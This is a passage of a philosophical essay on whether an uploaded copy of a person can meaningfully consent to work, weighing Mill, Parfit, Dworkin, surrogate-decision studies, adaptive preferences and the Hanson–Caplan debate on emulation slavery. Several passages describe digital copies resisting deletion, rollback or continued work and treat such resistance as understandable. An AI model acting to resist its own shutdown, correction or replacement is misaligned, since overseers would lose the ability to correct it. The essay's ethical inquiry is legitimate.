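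John Stuart Mill set the best-known limit on binding oneself in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void. People's choices are usually left alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice would give up all later use of it. Mill extends this reasoning to other agreements, doubting that any should be wholly irrevocable unless it concerns money or money's worth. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's opinion that agreements for personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

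Ada's plan looks fairly mild by these standards because it lasts only thirty days. If she deletes the copy at the end, though, how mild it is depends on whether the copy is a new person. If Ada and the copy are one person, the audit takes up a month of a very long life, but if a new person began on Sunday night, that person spends their whole life in compulsory service. Even in the milder version, common-law courts generally won't order people to carry out a contract for personal services, although they may award damages if someone walks out, which the copy would have no money to pay.

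Insisting that the copy is her own later self therefore doesn't help Ada much. *How should we treat our future selves?* describes care for one's future selves as a moral requirement that other moral considerations can outweigh. Anyone who agrees will want to know what Ada has done to make the month bearable, whether or not the copy is her.

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction by the pseudonymous DataPacRat, imagines someone who takes that question seriously in advance. It is written as a user manual from 2040. LoadBear is an em, scanned from the brain of a man who died in 2028. His running copies have decided that their best protection against permanent deletion is to let anybody download and run him, on certain terms. Users may not torture a copy or burden it with unreasonable debts, and they must either give it a reasonable chance to pay off what it owes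 or set it free. They must allow each copy uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the Government of Canada. They also need a copy's consent to roll it back to an earlier state, since this is much the same as deleting it. LoadBear's agreement to waive a term doesn't count if someone got him drunk to obtain it.

This is close to what Hanson meant when he wrote that ems can agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. But a new LoadBear hasn't agreed to anything, even in the inherited sense, because the saved file contains his memories only up to his death and the running copies settled the terms later. When he wakes up, he learns from a script that he is now an em and that the Instrument is in effect. According to the FAQ, he can be expected to keep to it because the user can slow him down or delete him, and because a reputation for keeping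 his word makes it more likely that some copy of him will survive indefinitely. The second motive is Lewis's weak wish, but LoadBear also has stronger ones. A copy that faces deletion without having agreed to it will almost certainly resist for as long as it can.

The story can't show that such terms would work, and its author doesn't assume that everyone would respect them. Of the copies that have made themselves known, 2,387 are running and 182 have stopped checking in, presumably because someone paused or deleted them. The Instrument mostly restrains the people who run LoadBear, and lets him leave if they break its terms. If a user cuts him off from the outside world, he will consider himself free and probably look for another server. Under the same terms, Ada's copy would be free to leave on its first morning, because no messages can leave the office.

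## When the copy changes or refuses

If Ada did last year's audit herself and lets the copy keep this year's fee, the copy will almost certainly accept the work on Monday morning, but it is harder to predict whether it will still accept on the tenth morning. The copy and the original begin to diverge as soon as both are running, and the differences in what they know, how they live and perhaps what they value tend to grow. By the second week, neither is quite the Ada who signed the contract, because the copy has been matching invoices while the original has been on a virtual beach.

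### How a copy drifts from its original

Some of the divergence comes only from what the copy learns. It may find that this year's ledgers are in a terrible state, or notice that the client is cheating its suppliers. It may then want to stop even though its values haven't changed, and Ada would want to stop too if she knew what it knows.

The work can also change the copy's character. A month alone with columns of figures might make a patient person irritable, or a careful person stop caring whether the totals match. It might also make the copy like ledgers more than Ada ever has, which would raise different doubts. A heavier burden will probably change the copy more, so Ada's approval goes out of date fastest for the worst jobs.

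The copy's relationships change even if it does nothing. On Sunday, Ada's friends are as much the copy's friends as hers. Two weeks later, they have had several dinners with Ada and may not know the copy exists. Its relationship with Ada changes most. On Sunday, a favour to Ada is a favour to itself, but by the second week Ada, who is enjoying herself, is a different person.

Nobody has observed an emulation change or refuse to work, so the most detailed descriptions are fictional. "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, taken from a volunteer named Miguel Acevedo. Copies of the scan wake up in good spirits and cooperate readily. They hesitate over menial work, such as driving vehicles or operating warehouse drones, but do it very well at first. The quality of their work drops within 200 to 300 hours, as the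 copies experience time, and they begin to revolt outright within another 100.

The copies in the story work about a third of the time. If the hours include rest, an Acevedo in Ada's office would start to slacken between the ninth and thirteenth days and rebel by about the seventeenth. If the hours count only work, at eight a day, the audit would end at about the time his work began to suffer. He might also last longer with ledgers than with drones, because the article rates him highly for financial analysis.

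The numbers are invented, but the story illustrates why a copy's willingness at the start is poor evidence that it will still be willing at hour 400. When a copy of Acevedo rebels, its users switch it off and start a new, cheerful one from the same scan. The living Acevedo also changes his mind. He comes to regard the scan as a terrible mistake and wants every copy deleted, but the courts rule that he has no right to control how people use it.

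In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), some copies want to stop almost immediately. Most copies in the novel are of people who were very old or dying, but 15% still decide soon after waking that they can't live this way, and use an exit that lets a copy shut itself down. All copies of young, healthy people who still have a body outside do the same. Paul Durham knows this and expects to be the exception. He wakes as the copy, wants to stop, and discovers that his original has disabled the exit. Durham's copy has hardly had time to acquire new values, so his difficulty is mostly in finding out that he is the copy. Acevedo's copies know what they are and take longer to turn against their work.

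### What a small daily risk adds up to

Suppose a copy that still agrees to the work has a 2% chance each day of withdrawing its agreement. The chance that it still agrees is 98% after one day, about 87% after a week, and about 55% after thirty days (0.98³⁰). Ada could therefore predict very accurately whether the copy will keep agreeing from one day to the next, and still do little better than chance at predicting whether it will finish the thirty days willingly. With a daily risk of 1%, the thirty-day figure is 74%, and with 5% it is 21%.

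The risk probably isn't constant. Isolation may get harder to bear as it goes on, or the copy may settle into a routine after a bad first week. The 55% is how confident Ada should be that the copy would still be willing, not the share of copies that would be. If she made a hundred copies from the same saved state and gave them the same ledgers, they would probably reach their limits at about the same time, so nearly all of them would finish or nearly none would.

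### How well people predict patients

Doctors and families face a similar problem with patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Some patients have left an advance directive, instructions about future treatment that they wrote while they still could. For the others, somebody has to use substituted judgment, which means guessing what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have tried to measure whether patients' wishes last, since a directive is useful only if they do, and how accurate the guesses are.

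*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combines 16 studies of how well surrogates, the relatives or friends who would have to decide for a patient, predict the patient's wishes. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical emergencies, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. One scenario had the patient in a coma after a stroke, unable to breathe without a machine, and asked whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stopped. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

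In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same researchers compared surrogates with a crude rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than average. Knowing the patient personally seems to have added very little accuracy. The researchers add that surrogates may do worse in real cases, when they have to reason under stress and sorrow.

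*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of scenarios with cognitive impairment. Agreement between surrogate and patient ranged from 33% to 100% across these studies, with a median of 71%. In at least two of the older studies, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about preferences or values, so conversation may help more than the 2006 figures suggest.

Ada has an advantage over these relatives because the copy starts with exactly her own feelings about tedium. If she asks whether she would do the job herself on those terms, she should be right about the copy's answer on Monday morning nearly every time. But she knows only the state the copy started in, which determines less of its answer with each day in the office.

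### How long preferences last

Even a perfect reading of someone's mind shows only her preferences at the time. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 59 studies that followed patients' wishes over time, 24 of them with usable figures. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to have it, and people who were already seriously ill changed their minds less than older people who weren't. That fits the idea that preferences are steadier in people who know the situation at first hand, as Ada does if she did last year's audit. But the studies' methods differed too much for the researchers to calculate an overall rate.

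Later evidence is less reassuring. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and counted everyone who changed a goal or preference at least once. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients did. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. More rounds find more changes partly because people asked seven times have more chances to give a different answer than people asked twice. Someone who changes her mind and then changes it back also looks stable if nobody asks in between.

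It makes sense for Ada to count everyone who changed their mind at any point, because the copy is in the office the whole time and the locked door matters if it wants to leave even once. A copy that agrees on the first day and the thirtieth may still have spent the second week wanting to get out. In some of the studies, changes of mind were also associated with hopelessness, depression or distress, which a month alone could well cause. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were also more likely to change their minds. None of these patients was deciding about dull work, so the percentages don't carry over to copies.

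### Software that guesses

Several groups hope that software can predict patients' choices better than relatives can. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest with up to 70.6% accuracy, and did better than the person's own partner. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older language model, 28 choices by each of 50 patients and had it predict another 20. It was right about 70% of the time, but when it was given only five choices, its accuracy was 53%, which is close to guessing. The patients were synthetic, with answers the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer.

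Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious plan, which is to train a language model on a patient's own data until it resembles a "digital psychological twin". They have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite a study in which models built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. (The 85% is itself a ratio. In the original study, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, the models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did.)

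People's own consistency limits any such predictor. If a woman gives different answers after two weeks, then a perfect record of her mind at the start won't match her at the end. Ada on Sunday is a better predictor of her copy than any of these systems is of a patient, but the same limit applies to her, and the audit lasts twice as long. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar point about software, that it may capture only what a patient prefers for her future condition, and miss the preferences of the future person. (The article also calls surrogates no better than chance, which is hard to square with 68%.)

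### Margo and the Russian nobleman

If the later person wants something different, someone has to decide whose wishes count. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin points out that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that what is best for her may depend on which we choose. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) weighs his best-known example, from *Life's Dominion* (1993), against the main reply to it. The example is based on Margo, a real woman with advanced dementia whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she became demented. Suppose she then gets pneumonia while she is still happy.

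Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the directive. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but in his view she can no longer form or revise a judgment about her life as a whole, so her earlier judgment stands. If she were still capable of autonomy, she could cancel the directive by making a new decision.

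On the tenth day, Ada's copy still understands contracts, can weigh a fee against a month without company, and remembers everything Ada believed about how to live. Dworkin's argument gives earlier selves about as much authority as any Ada could find, but it gives her none over a lucid copy. Margo's directive also concerned her own remaining life and served her idea of a good one, whereas Ada's instructions cover a month that the copy has to live through. In the version where Ada keeps the fee, the purpose of the instructions is to give her a holiday.

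The cases also raise doubts about identity for opposite reasons. Dworkin holds that a person survives serious dementia, though he notes that on many philosophical theories the loss of memory and personality would leave a new person in her place. On Monday the copy has all of Ada's memory and personality, but one can doubt that it is Ada because someone else has them too.

In the best-known reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten their deaths. In her slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, she gives her reasons for limiting such directives: people face barriers to an informed choice, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and the directives may harm the people who end up living with it. An Ada who did last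 year's audit has mostly overcome the first two problems, but one who has never done it unpaid has not. In either case, the copy may still be harmed.

Dresser's view would matter most if isolation left the copy unable to decide anything, which would make it more like Margo. Dworkin might let Sunday's wishes govern if they expressed one of the copy's deepest commitments, but an audit for a client probably doesn't. Dresser would presumably let the copy out of the office because it was miserable. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, gives another reason to listen to the copy. She disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and argues for a different account of the capacity for autonomy. A copy too distraught to discuss its contract might still care a great deal about not being alone.

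Parfit's Russian nobleman is a better match for a copy that stays lucid. He is a young socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants. Since he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will hand over the land automatically, and only his wife can revoke it. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks it might seem to her that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking cannot release her from it.

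Like the nobleman, Ada arranged on Sunday for someone to hold her later self to a plan. But he was protecting an ideal he thought essential to who he was from decades of comfort and property, while she is protecting an audit from ten days of boredom. Under his document the older man loses some land, but nobody locks him up for a month. The nobleman's wife is in difficulty because only the young man could release her, and he is gone. Sunday's Ada has a successor on the beach who could end the arrangement with one message if the office accepted messages.

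It is also unclear which of Ada's successors has lost her ideals. Suppose that on Sunday she disapproved of people who live off others' unpaid work but talked herself into making an exception. By the tenth day, the copy may have returned to her old principles while Ada has got used to the beach. Ada would then resemble the middle-aged landowner more than the copy does.

### Deleting the copy before it changes its mind

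To keep divergence from causing trouble, Shulman suggests that members of his superorganisms "could consent to deletion after a limited time", before their values could change. Fresh copies from the same saved state would replace them. His main concern is trust. A government could test the loyalties of one emulation exhaustively, staff its army and police with copies, and replace each copy after a short shift. Teams inspecting another country's weapons could regularly revert to an earlier state, so that the country would worry less that they would use what they learned to attack it.

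Ada could run the audit by starting a new copy from Sunday's file each morning and deleting it each evening. Each copy would be about as close as a copy can be to the Ada who signed. But this would not necessarily make a refusal less likely. If the risk of refusal is 2% every day, and each day's result is independent of the others, a refusal is as likely among thirty one-day copies as it is from one copy that runs for thirty days. The method helps only if the risk starts low and rises the longer a copy runs.

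If deleting copies early does help, it keeps the prediction accurate by removing any copy that would later prove it wrong. A landlord who surveyed his tenants on the day they moved in and evicted them before winter could get excellent and sincere reviews, but they wouldn't show whether the heating works. Early deletion also changes the terms. Ada's willingness to spend a month on ledgers is no evidence that she would accept one day of ledgers followed by deletion.

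A copy might still sincerely prefer this. Shulman suggests that someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity may regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. The fair time to ask them is while they still have the memories they would lose. The nobleman's case suggests another motive, since someone who thinks that losing his ideals would be a kind of death might choose a short life with them over a long one without them. Similarly, a copy devoted to honest accounts might want to be replaced by a fresh one before it became careless.

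Deleting a copy like this is different from ignoring one that refuses. If the copy agrees at every moment of its life, including the last, Ada never overrides it, and the copy that would have refused on the tenth day never exists. It is hard to see how she could wrong someone who never exists. But she does need the existing copy to agree to its own deletion that evening, and she can get that agreement only by asking and letting the copy live if it says no. A copy that doesn't want to be deleted has good reason to say so, and if the method allows for that answer, it can no longer guarantee that no copy will diverge.

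In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that copies who adapt to different tasks may change in their values as well as their skills, and that nobody knows whether values are a separate part of the mind that could stay fixed while the rest learns. By the twelfth day Ada's copy has learned the ledgers, and a new copy from Sunday's file would have to start again. Shulman's answer is to take another snapshot once the worker has learned the job. But that snapshot would also include any opinions she had formed about the ledgers.

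### When the copy says no

On the tenth morning, the copy closes the ledger and refuses to continue. If Ada's approval on Sunday was evidence of what the copy wanted, this refusal is better evidence and supersedes her prediction.

Treating the prediction as a kind of authority gives it no more force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists roughly agree that doctors must defer to patients who are capable of deciding, and a surrogate is needed only for patients who aren't. A daughter may have guessed her father's wishes correctly for years, but if he wakes up able to decide and disagrees with her, doctors must defer to him.

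Ada's prediction on Sunday may still affect how we judge her. If she had good grounds for expecting the copy to agree, asked it when it woke, and opened the door when it refused, she may have done nothing wrong in the first nine days. If she keeps the door locked on the tenth day, those grounds don't excuse confining the copy from then on.

Ada might object that the copy's refusal doesn't count because isolation has clouded its judgment. That may well be true, but then its agreement wouldn't count either. The natural remedy is to let the copy out of the sealed office and, after it has spent a few days among friends, let it decide whether to go back.

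Suppose the surgeon who copied herself to treat earthquake victims has a copy that wants to stop in the middle of an operation. The copy probably ought to finish because the patient depends on it. The same would be true of the original surgeon or an unrelated one, so the duty doesn't rest on what the original predicted. No patient depends on the audit, and if it's urgent, Ada can come home and do it herself.

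### Asking again

Ada could avoid relying on an old prediction by asking the copy regularly. Funer and Hempeler (2026) recommend something similar for patients. They accept that software may help when there is no explicit guidance, but worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract people from using digital tools to help patients plan ahead and record their wishes. Finding out what a copy wants is easier than it is with such patients, because the copy is awake and can be asked.

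If she asks once a week, a copy that changes its mind at a random time will wait three or four days on average before anyone finds out. Asking every morning cuts the average wait to about half a day. An exit that the copy can use at any time is better than either, but daily questions might still be worth having, since someone who is tired and lonely may put up with a job they would turn down if asked directly. If the work stops unless the copy agrees to another day, the copy won't have to keep working just because it said nothing.

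The client's confidentiality is hardly an obstacle. If the first refusal ends the work, outsiders can learn only which day the copy stopped, or that it never did. Those 31 possibilities can convey about as much information as a single letter of the alphabet, which is far too little to leak a ledger.

Ada also has to let the copy refuse without punishing it. If refusing leads to deletion, or to being on its own with no money, the copy may say yes for thirty mornings without ever meaning it. A refusal also has to last, because asking every hour until the answer changes wears the copy down. Worse, because the copy is software, Ada could restore it to its state on Sunday night and ask again, which is what Acevedo's users rely on. The restored copy would agree sincerely, not knowing it had ever refused. Renewed consent therefore gives little protection unless the copy also has a say over being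 rolled back.

All this makes the arrangement less profitable for Ada. If the daily risk is 2%, there is a 45% chance that the copy won't finish. She would have to warn the client, arrange a replacement or be ready to finish the work herself. Employers whose workers are free to quit already face this problem, and some deal with it by making the job more pleasant.

### A copy made only to be asked

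Ada could reduce the guesswork by waking a trial copy in the office, explaining the terms and asking whether it agrees. If it does, she can go ahead with the copy that will do the work. The two start from the same state, so the trial copy's answer is extremely good evidence of what the worker will say in its first few minutes.

But the trial copy has already been through part of what Ada is asking about. It expected a holiday, woke up in an office and learned that the savings and friends it remembers belong to somebody else. If it objects to being made at all, the objection comes too late. She also cannot simply switch it off once it has answered. That would give it a life of ten minutes, and she could only find out beforehand whether it would accept such a life by making another copy and asking that one.

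A trial can't reveal much about the later days unless it lasts as long as the job, so somebody has to do the full month of ledgers. This could be worthwhile if many copies will follow. Before John Smith made his 10,000 workers, he could make one, pay it properly, let it quit whenever it wanted and ask it every day what it thought. If it quit in the second week, the others would probably want to quit around then too, and he should make other plans. If it stayed to the end and said it would do the job again, he would have much better grounds for making the rest, though its agreement would cover only its own month and each of the others could still refuse.

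If Ada needs only one copy, a trial is pointless. She can ask the copy that will do the work, start the audit if it agrees, and let the copy quit at any time.

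## Whether a copy's agreement can be trusted

Suppose Ada explains the terms to her copy and leaves it free to refuse, and the copy agrees. This is actual consent, and between two ordinary adults it would usually be enough. But people agree to bad terms for many reasons, and copying adds a few more. Ada may have lived so badly for so long that a month of unpaid bookkeeping seems normal to her, and therefore to the copy. A company may have asked a thousand uploads and copied the only one who agreed. The copy may have talked itself into the job after finding that it had no money and nowhere else to go. Or someone may have edited the file overnight to make the copy enjoy bookkeeping.

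### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to challenge the view that a society should simply give people what they want. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, because he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. The fox's indifference to the grapes is the standard example of an adaptive preference.

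Elster distinguishes the fox from people who choose to want less. A Buddhist may train herself to want little because she has decided to live that way, whereas the fox's wants change without his noticing. The fox also belittles what he can't have, while someone deliberately shaping her character tends to find more to like in what she can have. If Ada's copy announces on the tenth day that holidays are overrated, it sounds like the fox. If it has started to enjoy hunting down a misposted invoice, it may just have found something to like about the job.

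The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who for much of her life carried bricks on her head at a kiln in southern India. The kiln paid men more and let them move up to better jobs, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were and didn't complain. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how justly others treat them. She prefers to ask what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy, enjoy company and have some control over their surroundings. By that measure, a copy fares badly during a month in the sealed office, even if it is content there.

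Serene Khader gives a more precise account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference should worry us when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved. Khader doesn't infer that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best of the food may be making a shrewd choice among the options she has. The sensible response is usually to talk to her and improve her options rather than overrule her.

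### People who have adapted well

Many disabled people say they are about as happy as anyone else, and others often attribute this to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to that explanation. If someone treats a disabled woman's contentment as a symptom of adaptation, nothing she says can count as evidence that her life is good, and the assumption that it is bad becomes impossible to refute. Anyone who wants to discount her opinion needs an independent reason to think she is mistaken.

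Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A man who once hoped to be a concert pianist and now loves teaching children has adapted to what was available, but it would be disrespectful to tell him he doesn't really like teaching. Bruckner thinks the important question is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

Copies deserve the same courtesy. Uploads may grow comfortable with things that horrify people who have bodies, such as spending a year switched off. Someone who regards every contented copy as brainwashed denies that copies can run their own lives, which is inconsistent with defending their right to consent.

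A workable test that borrows from both sides would treat a copy's agreement as suspect when most people with decent alternatives would refuse the terms and the copy's poor options, or somebody else's interests, explain why it accepts them. If the problem is poor options, Ada can improve them by giving the copy enough money to live on for a few months and letting it see its friends. She can then tell it everything she knows about why it might have agreed, and ask again. If it still wants the job, its choice deserves respect even if nobody else can see the appeal.

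This costs money, which is presumably why people seldom do it for one another. It also works only if better conditions could change the preference, so it won't expose a preference that a designer has made permanent.

### When the original has already adapted

Ada, a hypothetical upload, has spent ten years on a server whose owner charges for every second and lets uploads rest for one hour a week. She has never met anyone who took a month off. When the owner proposes that a copy of her do thirty days of unpaid bookkeeping, both she and the copy think the request is normal.

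In this version, the first three premises of the consent argument are true: the two minds have the same values, Ada approves, and the copy approves. But a faithful copy has Ada's low expectations too, as would ten more copies. They would all agree for the same reason she does, so their agreement adds little independent support to hers.

Enoch distinguishes between autonomy as sovereignty (having one's decisions respected as one's own) and autonomy as nonalienation (living in line with what one most deeply cares about). In his 2020 article he argues that a preference partly shaped by injustice is to that extent not autonomous in the nonalienation sense, though the person may still be entitled to have her decision respected. On that view, a neighbour who stopped the copy from taking the job would be interfering with the copy's own decision. But the server's owner couldn't cite the copy's agreement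 as proof that the arrangement suits what the copy most deeply cares about.

Simply banning the work might also leave Ada and her copy worse off, if the ledgers are the best work on offer. That objection is fair when an employer finds people in poverty and offers them a bad job that beats the alternatives, but much weaker when the employer caused the poverty. The owner set the price of a second and could lower it, or move Ada to a better server for three months before asking her.

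### One willing person in a thousand

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 people would refuse some harsh job and one would sincerely accept it. Nothing bad in that person's past explains the acceptance. An employer then copies only that person.

| Copies made of the willing person | Minds that accept | All minds | Share that accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 | 50% |
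| 10,000 | 10,001 | 11,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,001,000 | 99.9% |

After a million copies are made, about 99.9% of all minds in the table accept terms that 99.9% of the originals refused, though nobody has changed their mind. A survey would show overwhelming support for the job, but most of that support would be one person's opinion counted a million times. Treating each copy's agreement as further evidence would be like Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The problem would also arise in politics. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate how such minds are created.

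If each of the million copies is sincerely willing, it may not be obvious who is worse off. A reader commenting on Caplan's *Econlib* post about enslaved emulations suggests, roughly, that employers could avoid the moral problem by copying people who enjoy servitude. Ordinary workers sort themselves in a similar way. People who like being up at night take night shifts, and few people think this makes their consent worthless.

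If only one nurse in a thousand would work nights for ordinary pay, a hospital that needs fifty night nurses has to pay more, or make the nights more bearable, until fifty people agree. The willing nurse gets the better terms too, although she would have settled for less. If the hospital can copy her, it needs nobody else's agreement. The other 999 lose their bargaining power, and she loses the benefit of their refusals. Her consent may be as good as it was before, but it no longer shows that a range of people would accept the terms.

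Selecting from those who accept also favours people who have misjudged the job. Suppose five people in the thousand accept, one because solitude suits her and four because they have badly underestimated how hard it is. An employer who picks one of the five at random has an 80% chance of copying somebody who is wrong about the job. If that happens, all million copies will find the solitude harder than they expected.

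An employer could even choose which of one person's moods to copy. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that trains and sells an emulation called Emma. The company finds that, for many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice vacation. If Ada would agree to the ledgers only on one unusually cheerful evening a year, a company could save her file that evening and start every copy from it, and each copy would sincerely agree.

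### Whether employers would choose the docile

In 2016, Hanson and a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, disagreed about how far such selection would go. In a review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, Caplan asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson's book predicts how emulations will behave by analogy with ordinary people, and the analogies would fail if employers copied only very unusual people. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan says at least 90% of the book's details are wrong in that case.

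Caplan later set out his reasoning in steps:

1. Most humans, and therefore their legal systems, won't regard emulations as human.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and the conditions in which the copies wake, so slavery will be an available option.
3. Apart from law and morality, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is uncertainty about what they can do, especially if the employer can choose docile ones.
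4. Copying removes the uncertainty. An owner can make a few dozen copies, threaten their lives to see how well they can perform, and then hold every other copy to that standard on pain of torture.
5. Human control is unlikely to lapse later, because emulations bred for docility, like farm animals, won't organise a rebellion.

He concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". This doesn't alarm him, because he doubts they would be conscious. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, since their owners don't have to spend anything to frighten them.

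Hanson's reply in *Caplan on Age of Em* is mostly about productivity. He expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than people today, but past workers also differed from us in both ways and were still recognisably human. For example, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and he thinks emulations are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture.

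Hanson reviews the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. Owners used close control and frequent pain for work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. For complex jobs, they usually gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some earnings. Hanson thinks ordinary debt could do the same for emulations without slavery. He found nothing on docility in the research on slaves. In personality research, docility is associated with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but also with neuroticism, which doesn't. He also expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first emulations would come from successful volunteers who didn't expect to wake up as slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either those people expect decent treatment or somebody has to kill them against their will.

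Some of Hanson's historical claims are doubtful. He says that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South, but in the South the figure was nearer a third by the 1860 census. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, argues that several of Hanson's statements are wrong or disputable. This doesn't much affect the question about copies, because no slaveholder could make a million workers from one person.

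Hanson seems right that a mind with almost no personality would be a poor lawyer or manager. Caplan's fourth step is also less secure than it sounds. As a reader pointed out, an owner who checks on fast-running workers once a day might be checking only once every three or four years of their time. But on the point that matters most for consent, Hanson concedes that if the law allows slavery and somebody enslaves even one productive emulation, copies of it "could fill a whole slave sector". He thinks demand for slave labour would limit the size of that sector.

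Selection weakens the consent argument even if neither of them is right about slavery. Hanson's 1994 forecast already relied on a few uploads who would accept low wages and copy themselves until wages fell for everyone. Employers only have to keep copying whoever says yes, and those people could be cheerful, talented and full of personality rather than robotic.

### Growing used to the office

Ada's own copy hasn't been through any selection, and we can suppose that her life has been good. The copy still has to decide what to think when it wakes up with no savings and remembers expecting a holiday. It could be angry for a month, but it would be easier to decide that Ada needs the rest more, that a month isn't long, and that it never much wanted the holiday.

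A locked door makes these thoughts more likely, but it can also make a copy want to leave. Elster points out that some people want a thing precisely because they can't have it. A copy might likewise want to leave mainly because it can't, and lose interest once the door is open. Its answer is therefore better evidence when the door is open, because a yes is less likely to be sour grapes and a no is less likely to be a reaction to being shut in.

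If Ada wants to know whether the copy has come to like auditing or has only given up on holidays, she can give it a week's holiday. A copy that really enjoys auditing will probably still enjoy it afterwards, while one that dismissed holidays only because it couldn't have them would change its mind once it got one.

Ada can't excuse herself by saying that the job was the copy's best option. An employer in a poor town might truthfully say that about the people he hires, but Ada decided how much money the copy would wake up with. If she had given it half her savings, she could trust its agreement much more.

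### Being glad afterwards

Suppose that after the audit the copy finds work, makes friends who have never met Ada, and has a good life. Ten years later it says it is glad Ada created it, even with the work on the ledgers. Ada might take this as proof that she was right, or she might have predicted it on the Sunday and used that prediction as a reason to go ahead.

Elizabeth Harman examines this way of thinking in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). In one example, a teenager is deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has the baby now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but it doesn't follow that she should. Similarly, parents who leave an infant's deafness untreated will later love the deaf child he has become and won't wish he had been a different person, but this doesn't mean they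 should leave it untreated.

Harman treats the later parents' gladness as reasonable, not as self-deception, because they now have someone to love, and we can reasonably prefer what we love to something that would have been better. But the people deciding beforehand don't yet have that attachment, so the later preference needn't be a reason for them.

Ada's copy is in a similar position. It is attached to its friends and to the person it has become, and it may suspect that it would never have existed without the ledgers. It can reasonably be glad that it all happened even if Ada should have let it keep the fee. Its answers to narrower questions are better evidence. Ada learns something about the loneliness if the copy says it wore off after three days, and something about the terms if the copy says it would take the same job again tomorrow, with money in the bank and the fee going to Ada.

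### Bostrom and Shulman on consent

The rule that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent, if it can give it, is only one of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions on the subject. Others concern agreement that a designer can arrange:

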